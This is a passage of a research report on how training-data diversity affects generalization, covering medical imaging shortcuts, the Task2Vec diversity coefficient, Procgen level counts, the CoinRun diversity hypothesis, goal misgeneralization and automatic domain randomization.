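Guessing by hospital is correct for sick patients at hospitals where the disease is common and for healthy patients at hospitals where it is rare. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whom this guess classifies correctly and fell for the rest, as expected if the network used the shortcut. Hospitals are easy to recognize from the images. A network could tell two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy from a patch of only 8 by 8 pixels.

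Diversity may still have helped in many of these cases. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of images fixed, including images from the second hospital improved worst-group accuracy in 49% of comparisons. They also removed healthy patients from one dataset until the disease was equally common in both. Removing these patients improved results in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but only 33 of the resulting networks did better than one trained on a single hospital.

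The choice of performance measure can hide the problem, because the shortcut itself can raise average scores. According to Compton and colleagues, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) found that combining two sources raised average accuracy and AUC on a test with images from both. The difficulty also arises with medical records. Tan and Shen (*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, 2026) found that adding intensive-care records from other sources could either help or hurt, and that many intuitive ways of choosing the data were unreliable.

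### The Task2Vec diversity coefficient

Text from the web has no list of scanners or hospitals, so researchers need another way to compare its parts. Lee, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Scale*, use the *Task2Vec diversity coefficient*, which they calculate as follows:

1. Draw 200 batches of 512 text passages from the dataset.
2. For each batch, take a fresh copy of the language model GPT-2 and train only its final layer to predict the next token in those passages.
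3. For every parameter, calculate the average squared gradient of the log probability of the model's predictions. These values are the diagonal of the *Fisher information matrix*. A value is high if a small change in that parameter would strongly change the predictions for this batch.
4. Treat the values as the batch's embedding, and average the cosine distance over all 19,900 pairs of batches.

A batch of patents and a batch of film subtitles depend on partly different parameters, so the distance between them is large. Like G-Vendi, the coefficient uses gradients, but it squares them and compares batches instead of single examples.

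To give the values a scale, Lee and colleagues also measured text that repeats one token almost all the time and text made of random tokens:

| Text | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Almost always the same token | 0.053 |
| NIH ExPorter (grant abstracts) | 0.150 |
| USPTO (patent backgrounds) | 0.158 |
| PubMed (medical abstracts) | 0.168 |
| HackerNews (discussions) | 0.201 |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 0.214 |
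| SlimPajama (mixed sources) | 0.221 |
| OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) | 0.222 |
| C4 (web pages) | 0.237 |
| The Pile (22 sources) | 0.246 |
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 0.250 |
| Random tokens | 0.404 |

The ranking is plausible, with specialized collections at the bottom and general web text at the top. But random tokens score far higher than any real text, so a higher value isn't always better. The coefficient also rises with batch size, and a GPT-2 with random parameters gives lower values than a trained one.

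The score also depends on how researchers form the batches. If every batch is half patents and half medical abstracts, the batches resemble each other, even though the dataset has two very different parts. A mixture of C4 and WikiText-103 scores 0.235 when each batch contains both, slightly less than C4 alone. It scores 0.271 when each batch comes from only one source and the researchers measure the distance between batches from different sources.

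### Does the coefficient predict performance?

The 2023 version of *Beyond Scale* only conjectured that the coefficient could help developers build better datasets. In a later version, Miranda, Lee and colleagues tested this by pretraining 44 models on patents, medical abstracts or an equal mixture of the two, with coefficients of 0.158, 0.168 and 0.195. Within each group of three models, the number of training tokens was the same. The table shows the loss of three sizes of GPT-2 on C4, where lower is better:

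| Parameters | Training tokens | Patents | Medical abstracts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 million | 550 million | 5.82 | 5.85 | 5.63 |
| 117 million | 2.2 billion | 5.29 | 5.30 | 5.15 |
| 204 million | 1.3 billion | 5.40 | 5.25 | 5.05 |

Miranda and colleagues report an average R² of about 0.8 between the coefficient and the loss. In all eleven groups they list individually, the mixture had the lowest loss on C4. On OpenWebText2, a similar web collection, training on medical abstracts alone gave a lower loss than the mixture in four of the eleven. Seven of the eleven groups, including three of those four exceptions, used models with 7 billion parameters trained on at most 25 million tokens. Those models had barely begun to learn, so the GPT-2 results are more informative.

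Miranda and colleagues chose what each model trained on and kept the other settings fixed, so the differences in loss were caused by the data. They attribute the effect to diversity, but the three datasets also differ in subject, style and vocabulary, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these properties from that of diversity. The R² can't separate them either, since it was calculated from only three values of diversity. The problem is worse for PadChest, where the training sets also differed in the number of sick patients.

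Selva, Vittayaareekul and Miranda (2025), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning*, compared twelve image datasets instead of three. The R² between the coefficient and accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.42, depending on the training method. The study did not control for the number of images, so differences in dataset size may explain some of the relationship.

The text results may instead reflect how closely the training text matches the test text. Chawla, Sahai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Importance of Data Alignment in Downstream Model Performance*, a paper that shares several researchers with *Beyond Scale*, trained 51-million-parameter models on the same patents, medical abstracts and mixture. They measured this match as *alignment*, 1 minus the average Task2Vec distance between batches of training text and batches of test text. Like FID, alignment compares two datasets,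 while the diversity coefficient and the Vendi score each describe one. Across a range of test texts, alignment had an R² of 0.8 with the loss. Loss was lowest when models were trained and tested on patents, even though patents are the least diverse of the three training sets.

A model trained on a mixture of patents and medical abstracts may thus do well on web text because the mixture is more varied, because it is closer to web text, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would need training sets that differ in diversity but are equally close to the test text. They could select these sets from one large pool, as in the fine-tuning experiments.

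## Games with more or fewer generated levels

A procedural generator lets researchers change the size of a training set without changing its source. They can produce 100 levels or 100,000, train an agent on each set, and test every agent on new levels from the same generator. In the studies of scanners, hospitals and text collections, size and source usually changed together.

### The standard test

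The standard Procgen procedure uses 200 training levels. To study the effect of the number of levels, N, researchers vary N and keep the number of training steps the same. In each training episode (one attempt at a level), the agent plays one of the N levels, chosen at random.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied this test to CoinRun, a game in which the agent jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The researchers trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on between 100 and 16,000 levels each, and the ninth got a new level in every episode, about two million in total. If episodes were equally long for all agents, the one with 100 levels played each level about 20,000 times, and the one with 16,000 levels played each about 125 times. The gap in performance between training levels and new levels was substantial for agents trained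 on fewer than 4,000 levels and still noticeable for the one trained on 16,000.

In 2019, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* extended the test to the 16 Procgen games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents with small training sets overfitted strongly in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) varied the number of training levels from 1 to 10,000 and found that the gap approached zero at around 1,000, although the pattern differed considerably between environments. These results do not suggest a single sufficient number of levels.

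### Why games differ

One reason is that the generators vary different things. In BigFish, where the agent eats smaller fish, the generator mainly sets when and where fish appear. In Maze, the generator builds a new maze of between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 squares. The number of possible layouts is small for the smallest mazes but becomes enormous as they get larger.

The amount of experience in each level probably matters too. In StarPilot, a shooting game, the agent meets many enemies in each level and can react to whatever is on the screen, so 200 levels contain far more than 200 useful situations. In Heist, the agent has to find keys in a maze, open locks and reach a gem, and it gets its only reward at the end, so 200 levels are closer to 200 examples. This explanation is plausible, but the Procgen experiments did not vary these properties separately.

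Training on more levels can also improve an agent's performance on those same levels. In many Procgen games, training performance rose with the number of levels once that number passed a certain threshold, whereas in supervised learning it commonly falls as the dataset grows. The Procgen researchers attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which a large set includes easy levels that teach the agent skills it can use on hard ones. They also trained agents on a single very difficult level in each of eight games. After 200 million steps, the average reward was still zero in all eight, because the agents hardly ever reached a reward by chance.

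Another experiment imitated older video games by giving agents the same sequence of levels in every episode. An agent moved on after each success and started again after a failure, so it rarely got past the twentieth level. In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels.

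### The same levels with different learning methods

How much an agent gains from additional levels also depends on how it learns. A 2020 competition, which Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, describe, used the 16 Procgen games and four new ones. Teams trained agents for 8 million steps per game, either on 200 levels or on unlimited levels, and the organizers tested both kinds of agent on 1,000 random levels. The table shows average scores on a scale where 0 is roughly what an agent achieves without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the maximum:

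| Team | 200 levels | Unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| MSRL | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| three_thirds | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Organizers' baseline | 0.20 | 0.37 |

All ten finalists scored between 0.14 and 0.32 lower with 200 levels than with unlimited levels. But TRI's agents did much better with 200 levels than the baseline did with unlimited levels. The team three_thirds was slightly ahead of MSRL with unlimited levels but far behind it with 200. MSRL penalized large network weights, which may have discouraged memorization. Teams could enter different programs in the two parts of the competition, so the comparison within a team is not perfectly controlled.

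Training on 200 levels has remained common. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) both use the first 200 levels of each game in easy mode. Researchers can compare learning methods this way, but they can't learn how performance depends on the number of levels without varying that number.

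### A small gap can mean little

Since even random play has a gap of about zero, Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compares trained agents with a player that chooses its actions at random. The agents trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps. Four of the eight games illustrate the problem:

| Game | Random player, new levels | Trained agent, new levels | Generalization gap |
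|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | −0.23 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 1.55 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 1.54 |

Miner and Heist have almost the same gap, but on new levels the agent scored five times as much as the random player in Miner and no better than chance in Heist. In CoinRun the gap was almost zero, but the agent reached the coin in only about 57% of levels. More training raised the Heist score on training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but the score on new levels stayed at chance. The longer runs also used larger batches of experience, so the number of steps was not the only change.

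Test scores also depend on how the agent chooses actions. A trained network gives each action a probability, and researchers can either draw an action from these probabilities or always take the most probable one. With the second rule, the same Miner agents scored 0.60, less than random play. Keshari checked the published code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on new levels, but in nine of these the rule was not explicit in the code that ran the test. Gaps from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same rule.

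### From generated levels to levels designed by people

All these tests use new levels from the same generator as the training levels. Justesen and colleagues also tested agents on five human-designed levels for each of four games. Their generators could produce between about 10⁸ and 10²⁴ levels per game, depending on the difficulty, and agents got a new level in every episode, so the number of levels did not limit them.

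To compare the generators with the human designs, Justesen and colleagues also produced 1,000 difficult levels for each game, reduced them to two dimensions and grouped them into clusters. The table sets the number of clusters beside the agents' results. The percentages are average scores divided by the maximum possible score, calculated from the published results for whichever training method did best on difficult generated levels:

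| Game | Clusters of generated levels | Score on generated levels | Score on human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 3 | 63% | 62% |
| Zelda | 1 | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | 1 | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | 19 | 57% | 0% |

Frogs had the most varied generator by this crude measure, but its agents never won a human-designed level. One of those levels has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four lie close to a single small cluster, so it is less clear why the agents failed on them. The Solarfox result comes from a single training run. Four games are too few to relate the number of clusters to performance, but they show that an agent can learn to play a generator's levels without learning to play other levels of the same game.

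In Zelda, Justesen and colleagues also trained agents on four of the human-designed levels. These agents scored 1.91 out of 8 on the fifth, while no agent trained on generated levels scored more than 0.96. On difficult generated levels, the agents trained on four levels scored 2.37 and the others scored up to 4.51. A few levels from the same source as the test level can thus be more useful than an unlimited number from another source, although a single test level is weak evidence.

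*Witness* (2026) distinguishes variety of levels from variety of rules. The team trained an existing model on fixed levels of several puzzle games, then tested it on unseen layouts with the same rules. The paper reports that the gains carried over, and concludes that the team can concentrate on adding new rules instead of new layouts. But the gains on the training levels were unstable. In three of the four games, the model completed fewer training levels after 30 training steps than after 10, and in one of those three it completed fewer than before training. The experiment therefore leaves open whether varied layouts would help in a longer and more successful training run.

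### The diversity hypothesis

The number of levels may also affect what happens inside a network. In 2020, a group of researchers trained an agent on unlimited CoinRun levels until it failed only about one level in 200, and then examined the features it had learned. A feature is *interpretable* if people can understand what it responds to and why that matters to the network. The group looked for features in three steps:

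1. Take the activations of the third of the network's five convolutional layers, the layers that process the image.
2. Calculate how much each activation raises or lowers the network's estimate of its chance of completing the level. This is called *attribution*.
3. Combine the activations that tend to contribute together into eight features, and look at the parts of the screen where each feature is active.

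Several features corresponded to recognizable objects, such as coins, saws and enemies moving left. To check this, the researchers edited the network so it could no longer use the saw feature. The share of levels in which the agent died on a saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while deaths from enemies hardly changed. The agent could still detect saws to some extent after the edit, since making them invisible on screen raised the figure to 32.20%.

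The researchers found interpretable features mainly in this one layer, which deals with objects and their positions, the things CoinRun's generator varies most. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and earlier layers seemed to have memorized particular arrangements of colours. It also has only a few simple rules, and later layers contained mixtures of objects that were hard to interpret.

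They formed the *diversity hypothesis* from this pattern. According to the hypothesis, a network will usually develop interpretable features at a particular level of abstraction if, and only if, its training distribution is "diverse enough" at that level. A level of abstraction is a kind of content, such as colours and edges, objects, or the rules of a game.

The "only if" half of the hypothesis is that features will not be interpretable without enough diversity, because the network can do well by memorizing instead of learning general features. The "if" half is that enough diversity will produce interpretable features. The researchers expected this half to hold very often in practice, but not strictly, because the features also have to be relevant to the task.

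### Features from 100 to 100,000 levels

To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained two networks for each of seven values of N. Two of the researchers then rated each network's eight features without being told N. They considered how consistently a feature responded to the same objects and whether its attribution made sense. They apparently gave partial credit, since 52.5% of eight features is 4.2.

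| Training levels | New levels completed | Run 1, rater 1 | Run 1, rater 2 | Run 2, rater 1 | Run 2, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62–64% | 52.5% | 8.8% | 15.0% | 3.8% |
| 300 | 67–68% | 22.5% | 8.8% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 73–75% | 11.3% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 21.3% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 45.0% | 26.3% | 23.8% | 45.0% |
| 10,000 | 97–98% | 90.0% | 56.3% | 53.8% | 72.5% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
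| 100,000 | 99% | 91.3% | 70.0% | 96.3% | 77.5% |

All networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so training performance did not show the difference between them. For the network trained on 100 levels, the estimated chance of success rose smoothly as the agent moved through a level, which suggests the network had memorized how long each level takes. Its features responded mainly to irrelevant objects in the background.

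The average rating was between 13% and 20% for up to 1,000 levels, then rose to 35% at 3,000 levels, 68% at 10,000 and 85% at 30,000. It did not rise further at 100,000. Performance on new levels improved by about 11 percentage points between 100 and 1,000 levels, while the ratings showed no clear increase. Between 10,000 and 30,000 levels, it improved by only about one point, while the average rating rose by 17. A network that has nearly closed its generalization gap may therefore still have features that are hard to interpret.

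The raters disagreed considerably, although the overall increase is much larger than their disagreement. The two ratings of a network differed by 17 percentage points on average, and by 44 for one of the networks trained on 100 levels. The researchers also acknowledge that raters could partly guess N from the smoothness of the graphs, and that the group stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which can exaggerate a trend. They call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

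The rating criteria also favour networks that generalize. According to the researchers, background objects should not be relevant to success, so a feature that responds to them gets a low rating. Suppose a feature responds reliably to one particular hill, which the network uses to recognize level 17. A person could understand this feature, but it would still get a low rating because it is useless on new levels. The low ratings for small N may therefore partly reflect memorization, even where the features are easy to understand.

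Performance on new levels also rose at every step from 100 to 100,000 training levels, so the experiment can't show whether diversity directly makes features interpretable or whether anything that improves generalization would do so. In the Procgen competition, agents trained on the same number of levels achieved very different results on new ones. Rating the features of several such agents, each trained on 200 levels, could help separate the two explanations.

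### Two meanings of "diverse enough"

The researchers describe training on 100 levels as making the training distribution less diverse. This is correct if "distribution" means the levels the agent actually plays, in which case N measures its diversity by the distinct count. In this report, the distribution is the generator, so its diversity was the same in all 14 training runs and only the sample size changed. In the mathematical bounds for reinforcement learning, N is also the number of draws from a fixed source.

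The result suggests using more levels from a generator like CoinRun's, but it doesn't show what would happen with 10,000 levels from a generator with twice or half as many kinds of object. More levels also can't add variety in anything the generator keeps fixed. For example, CoinRun's coin is always at the far right, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents learned to look for it elsewhere only after its position varied in training.

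The hypothesis also requires a measure of diversity for each level of abstraction, and nobody seems to have supplied one. N is a single number for the whole network, so it can't distinguish between layers. Counting the kinds of object wouldn't work either, because a hundred CoinRun levels probably contain every kind in the game, yet the ratings rose mainly between 1,000 and 30,000 levels. If the hypothesis is right, the diversity that matters for the third layer must be in how objects are arranged, since new arrangements keep appearing as N grows.

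Similarity-based scores might solve this problem. One could calculate three Vendi scores for the same set of levels, basing similarity first on small patches of pixels, then on the positions of objects, and then on how the game responds to actions. These scores would correspond roughly to three levels of abstraction. Under the hypothesis, raising only the first score should make mainly the early layers easier to interpret. The researchers noted that stating precisely in what sense CoinRun lacks visual variety or variety of rules would require a distribution over a wider class of games.

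### An attempt to add visual variety

The same study includes one attempt to increase diversity at a low level of abstraction. *Feature visualization* starts from an image of random noise and gradually changes it to activate a chosen feature as strongly as possible. For networks trained on photographs, the result often shows what the feature detects, such as fur or wheels. For the CoinRun network, the result was only shapeless clouds of colour.

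The researchers suspected that the network had seen too few visual patterns. They retrained it on a version of CoinRun with procedurally generated sprites, the small images that represent objects. They also added two kinds of noise to the screen and briefly tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to mislead it. None of this noticeably improved the visualizations.

They attribute this to CoinRun not requiring much visual skill, even with varied sprites. A network can identify an object from a small group of pixels and ignore the rest. They conclude that diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task requires. This is sensible, but it makes the "if" half of the hypothesis harder to test, because whenever added variety fails to produce interpretable features, one can say that it was not the relevant kind. A useful version of the hypothesis would need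 to specify in advance which variety is relevant.

The visualization method may also have caused the failure. When the researchers instead collected parts of real screens that activated a feature, they could recognize what many features detected. The poor images therefore do not prove that the features were uninterpretable.

### Later studies of representations

As of late 2026, no one appears to have repeated the experiment with different numbers of levels and independent raters. More recent studies instead examine particular mechanisms that could connect levels, features and generalization.

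*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) measured how much information a network's features contain about which training level the agent is playing. Many agents consist of an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The two can share features or learn separate ones. In Procgen, using separate features instead of shared ones reduced the information about the level by 20% in the actor's features and increased it by 35% in the critic's.

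Garcin and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. To choose an action, the agent only needs to know whether the current part is defective. To estimate future reward, it also needs to know how many parts are left, which depends on the level. An actor that uses information about the level may learn a rule that works in training but fails on new levels, such as "three parts on the line means level 1, and in level 1 the triangle is defective".

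This matters for the CoinRun ratings, which were based on how features affect the critic's estimate of success. Information about particular levels is more useful to the critic than to the actor, and the two shared their features in the CoinRun network. Ratings based on how features affect the choice of action might therefore have been higher for small N, though nobody has checked this.

Garcin and colleagues also found that the variety within each batch of experience matters. Some training methods update the actor's features to predict future reward. More updates of this kind mainly increased the information the features held about the level, and agents performed better only when the updates used large, varied batches. One explanation is that a pattern has to hold in many levels to be useful for the whole batch. The number of levels in the training set therefore doesn't fully describe the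 variety an agent learns from, since an agent with 10,000 levels may still learn from a few at a time. The study did not compare different values of N or examine whether people could understand the features, so it is not a test of the diversity hypothesis.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, bears on the "if" half. It studied a Heist agent that used a network with five convolutional layers, modelled on the CoinRun network. The network did not learn to play successfully with the usual 200 to 500 levels, so the researchers gave it unlimited levels and trained it for about 800 million steps.

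In the later convolutional layers, they found that the same channels, or groups of activations, responded to the three keys and the gem, at different strengths. They had expected separate channels for each object. When they placed different objects at the end of the same path, the activations rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.93 to 0.96. They also trained *sparse autoencoders*, which are meant to split activations into simpler features, but these did not separate the objects either.

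Unlimited levels therefore did not lead to one feature per object in these layers. Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on what "interpretable" means. A simple classifier using one layer's activations could identify the object the agent had to reach next with 99.3% accuracy. Strongly negative activations also marked the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit. When the researchers set the activations to zero everywhere except in one arm of a test maze, the agent always went to that arm. This mechanism is understandable, but it is not the kind the CoinRun raters were looking for.

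The Heist agent also shows the effect of a key order that never varied. In every level with all three keys, the agent has to collect them in the order blue, green, red. In a test maze without locks, where it could go anywhere, it still went to the blue key first 93% of the time. It trained on unlimited levels, but none required a different order. This result comes from one game and one small network, and there was no successful agent trained on fewer levels to compare it with.

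Other research looks for *semantic clustering*, in which a network gives similar internal representations to inputs with similar meaning. This is well known in language and image models but much less studied in reinforcement learning. In a game, all situations where the agent is about to jump over an enemy might form one cluster, whatever the background looks like. A network that memorizes might instead group situations from the same level. Measuring this for agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels would test the hypothesis with less reliance on the judgment of individual raters.

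## Experiments that vary a generator's settings

Two training sets with the same number of levels can differ greatly in which generator settings they vary. If the generator exposes its parameters, researchers can measure this difference directly and can vary one setting while keeping the others fixed.

### Ranges, combinations and entropy

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of each parameter's range that the training levels cover. A stricter measure is the share of all combinations of parameter values that appear in the training levels. The entropy of the sampling distribution also reflects how often each combination occurs.

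Suppose a simulated kitchen has ten settings with two values each, such as lights on or off and floor dry or wet. This allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different kitchens. A researcher trains a robot in a baseline kitchen, with the lights on and the floor dry, and in ten others that each change one setting. These 11 kitchens include both values of every setting, so they cover each setting's full range. But they are only about 1% of the possible combinations, and none has a wet floor with the lights off.

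We can also count pairs of values, such as "lights off, floor wet". There are 180 of these, four for each of the 45 pairs of settings.

| Training kitchens | Single values reached | Pairs of values reached | Full combinations reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, and one with all ten settings changed | 100% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Baseline, and ten with one change each | 100% | 75% | 1.1% |
| Eleven drawn at random | almost 100% | about 96% | about 1.1% |

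Eleven random kitchens cover as many full combinations of settings as changing one setting at a time does, but they cover many more pairs of values. Counting pairs is therefore useful when training can cover only a tiny share of the full combinations.

If the robot practises equally often in the baseline kitchen and the ten kitchens that each change one setting, the entropy is log 11 = 2.40, compared with log 1,024 = 6.93 for all possible kitchens. The entropies of the separate settings add up to the total entropy only if the settings vary independently. In the two-kitchen design, each setting has an entropy of log 2, and the ten add up to 6.93, although the robot sees only two kitchens.

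The number of possible combinations can also make a generator seem more varied than it is. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, present a generator of research tasks for AI agents. In each task, the agent has to improve some parts of a machine-learning algorithm using one group of datasets, and the algorithm then faces a test on another group. A research area with m replaceable parts, d datasets and b software variants has

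6b · (2ᵐ − 1) · (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

tasks. The 6 comes from three ways of scoring the result and two kinds of starting code. The last factor counts the ways to use each dataset for development, for testing or not at all, with at least one dataset in each of the first two groups. With six parts, ten datasets and two variants, there are about 43 million tasks. An eleventh dataset triples this number, but most of the new tasks closely resemble old ones.

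### One constant in 100,000 levels

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The levels had different obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, is now called *goal misgeneralization*.

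An agent that runs right still touches many coins by accident. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose randomly between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in about 55.5%. *Goal Misgeneralization* includes a more direct check. When the researchers made the coin invisible, the agent's average reward stayed nearly the same. This agent had almost 100 million training levels available, about a thousand times as many as Koch and colleagues' agent, and it still ran to the end.

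The constant may also have affected the features inside the network. In 2020, researchers examined a CoinRun network and found one feature that seemed to detect coins. jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, repeated the analysis of that network on levels with randomly placed coins. Coins now appeared in several features, sometimes mixed with saws or coloured ground, and no feature seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. jbkjr and Langosco call these results somewhat inconclusive, and the researcher Jacob Hilton pointed out that their test levels came from a slightly different version of the game than the network's training levels. Still, a feature that looks interpretable on training levels may partly depend on something that never varied there.

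### How many exceptions an agent needs

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. They distinguished *goal failures*, in which the agent misses the coin but reaches the end of the level, from *capability failures*, in which it dies or gets stuck before reaching either.

Goal failures became less common as the share of random coins rose. Commenting on jbkjr and Langosco's post, adamShimi said the published graph shows that random coins 2% of the time cut goal failures to about a third, and noticed that capability failures became more frequent. adamShimi guesses that a few random coins teach the agent that running right is not enough, but not how to reach a coin reliably, which the experiment doesn't test. The drop in goal failures alone exaggerates the benefit, since some of the agents that stopped running past the coin may have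 died or got stuck instead.

Such a change barely raises entropy. If we count "coin at the end" and "coin elsewhere" as two types, placing the coin randomly 2% of the time raises the effective number at order 1 from 1 to only 1.10. The order-0 number, which ignores frequency, doubles from 1 to 2. When a setting has been constant, making it vary at all can matter more than how evenly it varies.

Varying a setting over only part of its range can be enough for agents to generalize to the rest. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, the researchers placed coins at intervals of 10% of the level's length. Agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level (three of the eleven positions) learned to collect coins anywhere in it. Similarly, in Goddard and colleagues' regression experiments, transformers trained on a sufficiently wide range of tasks also did well on tasks outside that range.

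Other games need more exceptions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and a simpler substitute require different behaviour:

| Intended goal | Substitute | Share of exceptions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | about 10% |
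| Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Open chests with keys | Collect keys | about 10% |

Their explanation is that an agent loses little by pursuing the substitute. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of levels are exceptions, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of average reward. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it may produce such an agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this outcome is possible, but not that it is likely, so their proof doesn't explain why the dish game needed fewer exceptions than the other two.

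An agent can also practise exceptions more often than the generator produces them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that search for levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and the agent's own. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods repeat such levels. In the corner game, all the methods succeeded when 1% of levels were exceptions. The most advanced method also made small edits to levels and used the best possible reward for each. It did very well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was an exception.

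The editing method did worse than random sampling in the game with keys and chests when it had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own attempts. A high reward is hard to reach by chance in that game's exceptional levels, so the method underestimated how much reward the agent was missing. If the generator never produces an exceptional level, a method that only repeats levels can't find one. Editing can help only if the edits can change the setting that the generator kept constant.

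### Settings that always change together

In the Atari game Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle each cover a wide range of heights, but most combinations of the two heights never occur because the paddle follows the ball. An agent can therefore use the paddle to tell where the ball is.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) describe earlier work showing that agents do this and play worse when the opponent is hidden or behaves differently. In their own tests, they changed Atari games by altering the games' memory. In one version of Pong, for example, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, which should not make the game harder. Across about 30 variants of 17 games, all ten kinds of agent they tested did significantly worse than in the original games. In a study with 128 participants, people adapted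 to such changes far better.

Some of the variants change colours or remove enemies, so not every drop comes from settings that were linked in training. But Pong has the same problem as the two kitchens. Coverage of single values and the sum of their entropies would both be high, while coverage of pairs would be low.

### Widening the ranges automatically

Robots can practise much faster in a simulator than in reality, but no simulator gets friction, lighting or motor behaviour exactly right. *Domain randomization* varies such settings at random during training so that the real robot is less likely to face wholly unfamiliar conditions. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) reports results for a network that estimates a cube's orientation from camera images. Without randomization, its average error was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. With randomization, the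 errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

Someone normally has to choose the range of each setting. OpenAI's *automatic domain randomization* (ADR) chooses the ranges during training:

1. Start with a single environment. For the robot hand, its settings came from measurements of the real hand.
2. From time to time, pick one setting, fix it at the lower or upper end of its current range, and draw all other settings at random.
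3. Record how well the agent does there. After enough attempts, calculate the average.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end of the range outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.
5. Train on environments drawn from the current ranges, and repeat.

Each setting has a uniform distribution between its lower limit φᴸ and upper limit φᴴ, independent of the others. With d settings, OpenAI measures the width of the training distribution by its average entropy:

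H = (1/d) · Σ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ)

H is measured in nats per dimension, where a *nat* is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms and each setting is a dimension. Doubling the width of every range raises H by log 2, or about 0.69. With ten settings, this multiplies the number of combinations at a fixed level of detail by 2¹⁰.

### Entropy and transfer to the real hand

OpenAI first tested ADR on a simpler task, turning a block to one requested orientation after another. An attempt ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or took too long. The table shows average successes over 500 attempts in simulation and ten on the real hand, with standard errors for the real hand in brackets:

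| Training | Time | Entropy | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR, small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 (0.9) |
| Ranges chosen by hand | 13.8 days | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 (1.1) |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 (1.2) |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 (3.6) |
| ADR, XL | longer | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 (4.0) |
| ADR, XXL | longer | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 (6.4) |

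Successes on the real hand rose with entropy across all the rows, giving a Spearman correlation of 1. But the small, medium and large policies are snapshots of the same training run, and the policies in the last two rows trained for longer and with more compute. Entropy rose with the amount of training, so we can't tell from these rows how much each contributed to the successes.

The comparison between the large ADR policy and the policy trained with manually chosen ranges is much better evidence. Both policies trained for the same time with the same network and learning settings. They did about equally well in simulation, but the ADR policy had almost five times as many successes on the real robot hand. Its entropy was at least 0.47 higher, so its ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide on average (geometric mean).

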